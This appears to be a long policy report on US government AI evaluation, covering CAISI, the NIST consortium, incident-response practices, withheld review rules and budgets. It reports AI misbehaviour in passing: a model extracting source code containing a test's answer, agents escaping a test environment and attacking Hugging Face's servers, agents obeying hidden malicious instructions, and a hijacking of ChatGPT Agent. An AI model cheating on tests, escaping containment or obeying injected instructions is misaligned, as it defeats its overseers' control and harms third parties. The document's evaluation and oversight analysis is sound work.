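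Evaluators can manage this by testing in stages, first on hidden data, then at a closed site, and then in a small part of the real one. AITE provides the first stage and is secure, but its scripted videos and image patches are not real-world settings. NSF's planning grants could lead to the second and third stages. As of December 2026, the Action Plan had not led to any confirmed federal testbed where outsiders could pilot an AI system in a sector the White House named.

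Healthcare delivery is the largest gap. It is one of the plan's three examples, and NSF listed it as a possible field in its 2024 call, but none of the four projects NSF described in 2025 is about care. Security also matters most there, because a pilot in a clinic involves both patients' records and their treatment. The OpenMined work might eventually help with the records. For the treatment, a hospital would need patients' consent, a doctor who can overrule the system, and a rule for when to stop the pilot.

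The White House also left government services out of its examples, perhaps because it wants systems that researchers can "translate" to the market. NSF's 2024 call, reprinted in University of Rhode Island's *Planning Grants to Create AI Ready Test Beds* (2024), had included the allocation of public services among its examples, along with social services that several city offices have to coordinate. Under that call, a benefits office and a nearby university could have applied together. Federal staff can still try models on GSA's USAi platform, but a benefits office would have to set up and pay for its own trial of claims sorting with real caseworkers and claimants.

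## Meetings and the NIST consortium

The benefits office would benefit from talking to agencies that have already run a trial of claims sorting before paying for its own. In the Action Plan, the White House asked for such meetings to be held at least twice a year under CAISI, with agencies and researchers together discussing how to build evaluations.

### What regular meetings can add

Suppose three agencies test the same model on the same 500 claims, and it scores 80, 86 and 91 percent. Because the claims are identical, the only chance variation comes from the model's inconsistency between runs, which moves a fairly consistent model's score by about one point. The rest of the gap must come from how the agencies ran the test. If their staff compared methods, they might find that one agency showed the model examples of sorted claims first, while another marked badly formatted replies as wrong.

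The agencies could then agree on one procedure and run the test again. If their scores were closer this time, other agencies could use the procedure with some confidence. Chemical and medical laboratories check each other in much the same way, by separately measuring the same sample and comparing results. The agencies would need at least two meetings, one to find out why their scores differed and a later one to see whether the fix worked, so a series is more useful than a single conference.

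Agencies can also use meetings to agree on what evaluators record. If every agency recorded the model version, the instructions and the number of attempts, the benefits office could judge whether another agency's result applied to its own claims.

Researchers would bring methods that agencies lack, especially for AI agents. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) argue that many existing evaluation practices are poorly suited to agents and that the field needs a research roadmap for measurement. They wrote for Brookings, a Washington think tank that runs meetings on the subject with Carnegie Mellon University. The organisers want attendees from universities, industry, government and civil society to agree on basic questions and set a research agenda.

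### The meetings since July 2025

The table lists the government meetings that come closest to the White House's request. Its last three columns cover the conditions that a single meeting can satisfy.

| Date | Subject | Host | Audience | Under CAISI? | Agencies and researchers together? | About building evaluations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated evaluations | CAISI | Foreign government testing bodies, industry, technical organisations | Yes | No | Yes |
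| January 2026 | Draft Cyber AI Profile | NIST's cybersecurity centre | Cybersecurity community | No | Unclear | No |
| March 2026 | International AI standards (webinar) | NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Anyone who registered | No | Open to both | No |
| 7 April 2026 | Tools for tracing agents' decisions (webinar) | Information Technology Laboratory | Anyone who registered | No | Open to both | Yes |
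| April 2026, planned | Barriers to adopting AI | CAISI and the White House science office | Healthcare, finance and education organisations | Yes | No | Partly |
| From 28 April 2026 | Cyber AI Profile, three sessions | NIST's cybersecurity centre | Cybersecurity community | No | Unclear | No |
| 14 May 2026 | AI incidents | NIST, including CAISI | Government, industry, universities, civil society | Partly | Yes | No |
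| From August 2026, expected | Consortium task groups | NIST | Member organisations | Unclear | Unclear | Mostly |

No meeting with a confirmed date meets all three of these conditions, so there are none to count toward the target of two a year. A lenient official could count three by including the December meeting, the April webinar and the May workshop, which is about the number the White House's timetable called for by the end of 2026.

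In its March slides, NIST listed its Information Technology Laboratory's webinar series under this recommendation, which it shortened to "Convene meetings…to share learnings and best practices on building AI evaluations". The shortened version omits the frequency, CAISI's role and the intended audience, and the webinars probably do not meet the last two conditions. More than 1,700 people registered for the March session, and over 1,000 had registered for the April session by 27 March, eleven days before it took place. NIST did not give attendance for either.

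A webinar mostly carries information one way. NIST's stated goal for the series is to share updates on its research and standards work and ask for feedback. The April session still covered the right subject. NIST researchers presented early work on "probes", automated tools that record how an agent reached a decision. In the benefits office, a probe might show which document the agent relied on when it put a claim in the routine queue. NIST also asked engineers and compliance officers to describe gaps in current evaluations, which could lead to an exchange. An opening slide of NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026) listed the next webinar as "Details Coming Soon!", and whether later ones took place is unconfirmed.

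CAISI's planned workshops on barriers to adoption were closer to what a benefits office needs, because NIST wanted to hear from people who buy, evaluate and integrate AI systems. But it invited three industries, not federal agencies. Whether the workshops took place is unconfirmed.

NIST held its January cybersecurity workshop to get feedback on its draft profile, which drew more than 1,400 comments, and arranged three follow-up sessions, starting on 28 April, to refine the text (NIST, 2026).

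Before the Action Plan existed, CAISI had come much closer to meeting the White House's request. Rao and colleagues describe three workshops on monitoring AI after launch that the centre held in April and May 2025. The first two brought together outside experts and federal agencies, and a larger third one included the consortium. In all, staff from more than ten agencies took part, along with about 200 outside experts, including model developers, companies that deploy AI, and independent evaluators.

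The centre also used the workshop discussions in a report, NIST AI 800-4. Two reviewers sorted quotations from the workshops and excerpts from 87 papers into the six kinds of monitoring the report describes. This took until March 2026, about ten months after the last workshop. The report includes participants' repeated requests for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. Holding similar workshops twice a year, with evaluation as the subject, would have met the White House's request almost exactly.

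Agencies still meet in CAISI's task force on national security testing, but it has no outside researchers as members and does not deal with benefits chatbots.

Even a well-attended series of meetings could focus on the wrong systems. Much of NIST's recent work concerns AI agents, but Dunietz, who works on standards at NIST, told GovCIO that "in practice everyone's still deploying predictive machine learning systems". These older programs estimate, for example, how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. He said the standards community had barely worked out how to evaluate them. Agencies would probably raise this quickly if they regularly took part in the meetings.

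### How the consortium works

The consortium is a standing group of outside organisations, so NIST does not have to find new experts for each workshop. NIST announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and its work began in January 2024. It had about 200 members at launch and more than 290 by March 2026. According to MeriTalk, the members include state and local governments, non-profits, and companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

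Each member signs a CRADA. Under federal law, a laboratory that signs one can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to the joint work, but it cannot pay the outside partner. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* sets out the rules for joining:

- Only organisations can join. Foreign ones can apply, and NIST vets every applicant.
- An applicant must have expertise, products, data or models to contribute.
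- The agreement has to name every person who takes part, even informally. A new colleague must wait until NIST returns a signed amendment.
- Organisations that cannot legally sign a CRADA may be able to join under a different agreement, at NIST's discretion.

The last rule might let a federal benefits agency take part, though NIST doesn't mention federal agencies there. Otherwise the agency would depend on what the consortium publishes, which has been very little. When NIST relaunched the consortium, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that this was the first news of it "in some time". NIST had not released records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

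The amended agreement prevents members from filling that gap. They may describe their role only in one fixed paragraph, which states that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products through the consortium. They may repost NIST's announcements, and they must send NIST any planned opinion article for clearance. These rules reasonably stop companies from advertising membership as a seal of approval, but they also make it hard for a member to say publicly that a task group has chosen a poor test.

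On 29 May 2026, ten months after the Action Plan, NIST introduced the "re-envisioned" consortium it had promised in its March slides. It renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, shifted its emphasis from safety to measurement, innovation and adoption, and invited new members on a first-come, first-served basis. NIST expected work to "resume in earnest" in August. Existing members do not have to reapply but must sign the amended agreement. The figure of 290 members therefore counts signatories to the original agreement, and the number who have signed the amended one is unconfirmed. NIST expects to review new applicants about twice a year. Since Trump's order in September, the group has been called the SI Consortium.

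In July, NIST listed six task groups:

- **Testing standard:** tools for the "zero draft" standard on testing and evaluation.
- **Annotation:** a toolkit for assessing AI's risks and impacts in the ARIA programme.
- **Evaluation methods:** a ranked list of gaps and open questions in evaluation science.
- **BENGAL:** work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, on leaks, faulty reasoning and other weaknesses of language models used in intelligence analysis.
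- **Documentation cards:** standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- **Chemical and biological security:** a group from the earlier consortium, which NIST is restarting.

The documentation group could help ordinary agencies soonest. If a vendor and the benefits office filled in the same card for their tests, staff could see at once that the vendor had used different instructions. The methods group should be able to start from existing work, such as Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks and Rao and colleagues' list of gaps in monitoring. None of the six groups is responsible for improving outside evaluators' access to models or protecting their independence.

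It is unconfirmed whether any of the six groups had published a product by December 2026. An earlier example of what such groups can deliver came from a consortium workshop in January 2025, where about 140 experts met to classify the tools that AI agents use. They proposed seven ways to classify the tools but did not settle on one. NIST published the results on 5 August, two weeks after the Action Plan.

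NIST developed two of these ideas in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which sorts tools by whether they help an agent perceive, reason or act, and sorts agents by what they may change and where their information comes from. An agent that only looks up the office's own rules has low exposure on both counts. One that reads documents uploaded by claimants and can freely edit their records has high exposure on both, because a hidden instruction in a document could make it change a record. The office could use this grid to decide which agent to test hardest, but it would still have to design the test.

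### The incident practices of October 2026

The clearest example of meetings leading to guidance is about how to respond when an agent misbehaves during training or a test. In the Action Plan, the White House asked NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on incident response, as Raunak and Cihon (2026) explained in opening the May workshop. This request is separate from the recommendation on evaluation meetings. NIST scheduled talks, a panel and breakout sessions for practitioners to describe their own methods. More than 400 people took part, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

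Five months later, on 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices concerning "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or safeguards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, while in a control incident the AI system is the source.

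If the benefits office tests an agent that may draft letters but not send them, and the agent sends one to a real claimant, that is a control incident. If the agent sent it because an uploaded document contained hidden instructions, the three agencies would treat the action as instructed, and therefore as an attack. The office needs to know whether hidden instructions caused the action, because better document filtering would not stop an agent that exceeds its authority unprompted.

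The word "significant" will cause more disagreement. In METR's test, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer. One developer might report this as a control incident while another records it as ordinary cheating, so their incident counts would not be comparable.

The practices cover preparing for incidents, and detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting them. Evaluators should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the test setup. Before starting, they should assess the risks and get their leadership's approval. They should use machines that they discard after one run, let the agent reach only approved network addresses, and have a way to stop it quickly. After an incident, they should confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work, and they should notify the government.

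Members of the consortium's Task Group 8, which deals with agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment, commented on the practices, according to ExecutiveGov. Their influence on the final text is unknown. The group was probably new, since it was not among the six listed in July, and NIST's report on the May workshop described convening it as a plan. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the practices are for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. An office testing a letter-writing agent can use the advice on containment, but it isn't the main audience.

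NIST also plans an "SI Incident Management Community of Interest", whose members would exchange lessons through workshops and exercises. Participants in May also asked for common formats for incident reports. If NIST sets this up, incident response could get the regular meetings and shared reporting that evaluation still lacks.

### The international network

CAISI's most productive meetings on evaluation have been with other governments. In November 2024, CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

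The network published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluations about two months after the San Diego meeting in December 2025, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It issued its best-practice document the following July. The open questions are particularly useful because an agency can see from them which parts of the advice could change.

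Ten government bodies with similar jobs can probably agree faster than 290 organisations, some of which sell the models under test. But the network's work isn't purely scientific. NIST describes CAISI's participation as a way to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and it plans to keep advocating for US interests in the network.

The network has shown that evaluators from different countries can agree on how to run a test. NIST's announcement of the San Diego results did not mention a joint test in which each member ran the same model on the same questions and then explained any differences in the results. US agencies could run such a test fairly cheaply. The benefits office would need two other agencies willing to try its 500 claims, and someone at CAISI to invite them.

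## Access to models and publication of test results

Three agencies comparing results on the benefits office's 500 claims could all use the publicly sold model. An evaluator testing whether the next model could help someone attack a power grid needs access before release, preferably to a version without the training that makes it refuse such requests. Only the developer can provide this access.

| Tester | What it can test | What the public sees |
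|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | The released product, through its contract or USAi | Whatever the office chooses to publish |
| Anyone with enough computing power | Open-weight models, whose files developers publish, including most leading Chinese ones | Whatever the tester chooses to publish |
| Independent evaluators such as METR | Closed models, as far as the developer allows | Often a report that the developer has reviewed |
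| CAISI | Closed models before release, often with weaker safeguards | Very little about US models |
| Agencies running the White House's voluntary framework | The most capable closed models, for up to 30 days | Nothing that anyone has to publish |

### What developers give CAISI

CAISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before and after a model's release, along with joint research. By the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

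Developers frequently give CAISI a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If evaluators ask a model 200 questions about breaking into a computer network, the public version might refuse 180 and answer 15 of the rest correctly, a score of 7.5 percent. A version without the refusals might answer all 200 and get 120 right, or 60 percent. The second score is closer to what an attacker could get out of the model after bypassing the refusals, so officials need it even if no customer will ever use that version.

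The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. To find out whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, evaluators would need classified questions and an answer key, which they could not safely send to a company's ordinary servers.

After a test, CAISI tells the developer what it found, and NIST expects this to lead to voluntary improvements. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI staff had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with a way of hijacking the agent, the staff could take control of the computer session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Because an attacker could have found the same weaknesses, telling OpenAI quickly mattered more than telling the public.

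CAISI, the federal testing centre, cannot make developers take part or fix the problems it finds. NIST did not disclose how early CAISI receives a model, how long CAISI may keep it, or whether a developer can object to a published result. METR, a small non-profit, does cover objections in its account of its contract with OpenAI, so the public knows more about the limits on METR than about those on CAISI.

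CAISI chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. Experts from the task force's member agencies can join evaluations and regularly give feedback on them. This is useful because a biologist at a health agency or a national laboratory may know which step in making a pathogen is hardest, while CAISI's measurement specialists may not. The task force has no public record of results that other agencies could learn from.

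CAISI also draws on outside evaluators. Its research agreement with Scale AI led to the DualChem benchmark. The terms and results of its research contracts with METR, the policy research organisation RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio are unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether the contracts give those groups access to unreleased models or only pay for test questions and methods.

### What CAISI has published

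Only a few of the 40-odd evaluations are known to have led to a public report. In late 2024 CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Most of CAISI's better-known reports since then concern Chinese models. Those reports don't depend on the developer agreements, because anyone can download the models. They also follow a White House request, made in the Action Plan, that CAISI evaluate Chinese models and publish the results where appropriate.

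In September 2025 CAISI reported on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with four US models, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private. Its main findings were:

- The best US model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
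- One US model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, across 13 benchmarks.
- Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading US models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work.
- With a common jailbreaking technique, which is a way of wording a request to get past refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the US models.
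- The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

The gap between 94 and 8 percent is too large to be due to chance or wording. Its meaning for a buyer is less clear, because GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 are available only through services their developers control, where extra filters can catch a harmful request. An organisation that downloads R1-0528 has to add its own filters. The figures are therefore a fair warning to an office that would install the model without adding any, but they are weaker evidence about a carefully protected installation.

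The "12 times" figure is also hard to use without the two underlying rates. It could mean 60 percent versus 5 percent, or 6 percent versus 0.5 percent, and a security officer would react very differently to each. The count of party narratives has the same weakness as GSA's tests for ideological content, because someone has to decide what counts as misleading.

Outsiders can check some of these results. A university could download R1-0528, run the public benchmarks and report any figures that differ. It could not repeat the private benchmarks, and no outsider can repeat a test on an unreleased American model with its safeguards removed.

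CAISI has since reported on three more Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

### June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. The following week Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. Hindustan Times reprinted the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally and work with other agencies.

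According to the Journal, officials had also told CAISI to take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI until the order was finished. By then NIST had emailed the text to its subscribers, so the agreements were already public.

The Journal's sources described a struggle over who controls testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to give security more weight. Other officials resented his growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role, while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow new product releases. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together, and the Journal quoted no denial of the halt.

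All of this comes from unnamed sources, but later events support it. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had suddenly stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre was no longer publishing its research.

Reports on Chinese models still seem to have come out that summer. The most likely explanation is that the halt applied mainly to American models. A report on GLM-5.2 reveals no US company's secrets, and it helps the administration argue that buyers should choose American AI. Alternatively, CAISI may have cleared some of the reports before the instruction, or officials may have approved them one at a time. The halt did not cover guidance, since NIST published its practices on AI incidents in October and its draft on uplift studies in November.

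Cairncross lost his post in November. Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, replaced him, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another reprinted Journal story. It is unknown whether she will let CAISI publish again.

### The voluntary framework

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a second route for the government to get early access to models. Trump gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process to determine which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and to design a voluntary framework for dealing with those models. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, models qualify based on their advanced cyber abilities.

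Under the framework set out in the Federal Register, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access so that they can, for example, find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool.

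Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version of the executive order because he didn't want to slow innovation. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The Treasury leads the work with the defence and homeland security departments. NIST, which includes CAISI, is one of several agencies they must consult, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Treasury is not known for testing AI, but it therefore has a larger formal role than CAISI, which had done more than 40 evaluations.

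The order rules out mandatory licensing, but events in the same month made the process look less optional, and companies may not feel very free to decline a review. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control office gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive, and Anthropic suspended two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. The office lifted the controls on 30 June, after Mythos 5 had returned to a limited group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed in late June to restrict its newest models to customers the government had vetted. These accounts come from Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that is suing the government, so they are one side's version, though the filing cites press coverage of the main events.

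The administration finished the framework by 1 August and showed it to several large technology companies in Washington on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would know the details. The framework applies only to closed models, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

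CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review or disclose that one took place. The public knows about one review because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The public does not know what the government tested or found, or whether OpenAI changed anything before the launch.

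### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control office. It asked for the text of the framework, the terms for companies, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the reviews, but not the classified benchmarks. It sued all four agencies on 1 September.

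In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies that it would release nothing, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal a few days later. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of what it withheld:

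| Records | Pages | Date | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the framework | 7 | 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberation |
| Draft of the executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

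The first message on the list about approved partners dates from five weeks before the framework was finished, so the government was clearing customers before it had final written rules. Its lawyers say that the partners come from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose organisations they already sell to.

The national security ground is the most open to challenge. It protects only properly classified records, and in August an unnamed White House official described the framework as unclassified, though the official said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) adds that the June order provides for classifying only the benchmarking. The government may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been wrong. If this ground failed, the others would still have to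 be argued separately, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of them in the documents it reviewed.

### The case for secrecy

The administration has explained its position mainly in that letter, where it argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The reasoning is easy to follow for the tests themselves. Criminals could use a published list of the attacks a model can carry out to decide which model to use. If the government published its benchmark tasks, developers could train on them, and a company that wanted to avoid a review could tune its model to score just below the threshold.

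The other argument is that publication could make companies less candid. A developer that lends CAISI a model without safeguards is handing over something dangerous and very valuable. The June order provides for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and limits on how the government uses a model. If companies expected every embarrassing result to become public, some would probably send a more polished version or stop taking part, and officials would lose information they could not get any other way.

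This argument is strong while a weakness remains open but weaker once it is fixed, as the ChatGPT Agent case shows. After fixing the fault, OpenAI itself described what CAISI had found, and the two organisations continued to work together. A rule delaying publication until after the repair, or until some months after a model's release, would address most of the companies' concerns.

The need for candour also doesn't explain why the rules are secret, since the companies already have them. Knowing that a review lasts up to 30 days, or who is eligible to be a trusted partner, is almost no help to an attacker.

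### The case for publication

More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the civil-liberties group CDT, according to Semafor and The Next Web. They argue, among other things, that smaller developers are at a competitive disadvantage because they have to guess what a review would require, while large laboratories have seen the rules.

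Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that decisions of such consequence should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye". *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that government tests are meant to give people a second opinion on a company's claims. If people can't see who tested a model or by what criteria, they have to take the White House's word as well as the company's, and approval may look like a favour or refusal like punishment. The piece accepts that details useful to attackers should stay classified, but argues that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria.

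That suspicion is harder to dismiss because CAISI staff were reportedly asked to answer informally to a White House office. A published method would let outsiders check whether two companies with similar results got similar treatment.

The scientific argument for publication is that it lets others find mistakes. Suppose CAISI finds that a model completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks, and officials let the developer release it. Another laboratory, with better tools and more attempts, might get the same model to complete 55. If CAISI had published its result and set-up, the laboratory could see that the difference came from elicitation, and officials could reconsider. If the result were unpublished, nobody would have a reason to check it. FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro both turned out to have serious faults, and federal tests could have them too.

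In AITE, NIST already keeps the test data secret but publishes the scores. CAISI could not always publish scores for dangerous abilities, since a high score would help attackers choose a model. It could still publish the name of each released model it tested, the length of the test, the general method, and whether the developer fixed the problems CAISI found.

### What outside evaluators gain and lose

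The secrecy about test methods hurts independent evaluators most. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's servers. By 26 August the non-profits METR and Redwood Research had published an investigation based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI published its own report the same day. Protect Democracy argues that evaluators studying this kind of failure cannot know whether the government's review tests for it, so they may repeat federal work or leave a gap they assume officials have covered.

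They also lose a point of comparison. An outside evaluator working under a non-disclosure agreement can't easily show that a company has withheld something. If CAISI had published a result on the same model, a large difference between the two results would have raised that possibility.

In return, independent evaluators gain influence. Because CAISI says nothing publicly about American models, journalists and buyers rely more on groups such as METR. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are both promoting independent evaluation firms. But the Associated Press notes that AI companies can restrict these firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing plays if the largest developers are encouraged to hire their own evaluators.

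Representative Josh Gottheimer, who has introduced a bill to make government reviews compulsory, said in November that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is probably right about tests that involve weapons secrets. But evaluators who get clearance to see classified benchmarks also accept limits on what they may publish, so clearing more evaluators would improve the government's tests without giving the public more information.

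Trusted-partner status could have been another way for non-profit researchers to get early access to models. But if the partners do come mainly from developers' customer lists, non-profits that study a model but buy little use of it may be left out. A hospital chain or a bank might then get early access to a powerful model while the researchers best placed to find its faults wait for the public release.

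## Staff, money and legal authority

CAISI has about $10 million a year to pay the people who run tests, check contractors' work, write guides and bring agencies together. No law specifically establishes CAISI, so a president or commerce secretary can change most things about it without asking Congress.

### What the White House requested and what Congress gave

The federal fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the year in which it ends. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from NIST's budget slides (2026), its slides from a year earlier, and the House Appropriations Committee (2026).

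| Fiscal year | NIST in total | NIST's laboratory programmes | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | 1,157 | 857 | 10 |
| 2026, requested | 832 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 2026, enacted | 1,847 | 844 | Up to 10 |
| 2027, requested | Unconfirmed | 729 | Part of a 17 increase for AI |
| 2027, House committee | 1,300 | 725 | Up to 15 |

For 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million. Congress instead raised the total by about 60 percent, but $405 million of the new money went to outside projects that members of Congress had chosen. NIST's own laboratories received slightly less than the year before.

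In the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million would go through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. Read literally, the instruction would allow NIST to spend far less than $10 million on CAISI.

CAISI had also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Action Plan therefore brought it no increase in the first full fiscal year after publication. The money can also be slow to reach staff. On 27 March 2026, almost halfway through the fiscal year, the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's plan for spending it, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

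For 2027 the administration wants to add $17 million for AI and expand CAISI, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14 percent overall. The House committee's $15 million for CAISI has to cover a new grant programme on the security of AI chips and ways to verify their location, so only part of the $5 million increase would pay for testing AI models. The fiscal year began on 1 October, and the final figure for CAISI is unconfirmed.

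CAISI's staff numbers are unconfirmed too. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing or contracts.

### Directors and departures

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, held the post for a few days. The White House had him removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over in April and left in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, mentioned other departures without giving a number.

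Recruiting was already difficult for CAISI, and Burns's removal makes it more so. Many of the people who know how to test the strongest models learned it at the companies that build them, and those companies pay much more than the government does. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that CAISI needs more resources and should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning temporary posts. Most of these recruits would have worked for a company whose models they might have to test, so a conflict-of-interest rule would serve CAISI better than case-by-case removals.

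It is also unclear who directs the staff. CNA, relaying The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage CAISI around April. The three senior officials the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason.

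Jay Clayton was to run the White House cyber office while Kirsten Davies, Cairncross's chosen successor, awaited Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Clayton is also the director of national intelligence and the president's AI coordinator. It is unclear whether the three officials have changed roles.

### The British institute

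The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. That implies a British budget of about $80 million as of November 2026, or very roughly £60 million. The British institute's current headcount is also unconfirmed, so the comparison covers only budgets.

It also leaves out much of the American effort. NIST's other AI work, which includes the hidden-data tests and the ARIA field studies, accounts for most of the $55 million. With that work included, NIST spends about two-thirds as much as the British institute, though some of the money goes to research and standards that have little to do with testing new models.

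The Energy Department funds classified AI research and runs three of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. The department and the National Security Agency belong to CAISI's task force on national security testing. If their experts work on an evaluation while paid by their own agencies, the cost doesn't appear in CAISI's budget. Nobody has published a total for all federal testing of AI models, and a fair comparison with Britain would also have to count what other British agencies spend.

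The one-eighth figure is still a useful comparison of the two central offices. CAISI has a similar job to the British institute's but far less money, and it also has to help write standards, track Chinese AI and promote American technology abroad.

### What an administration can change without Congress

The Commerce Department set up CAISI's predecessor in 2023, and CAISI works under powers that Congress gave to NIST. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST can also do research, help write voluntary standards and sign research agreements with companies, but none of these powers lets CAISI require a developer to hand over a model.

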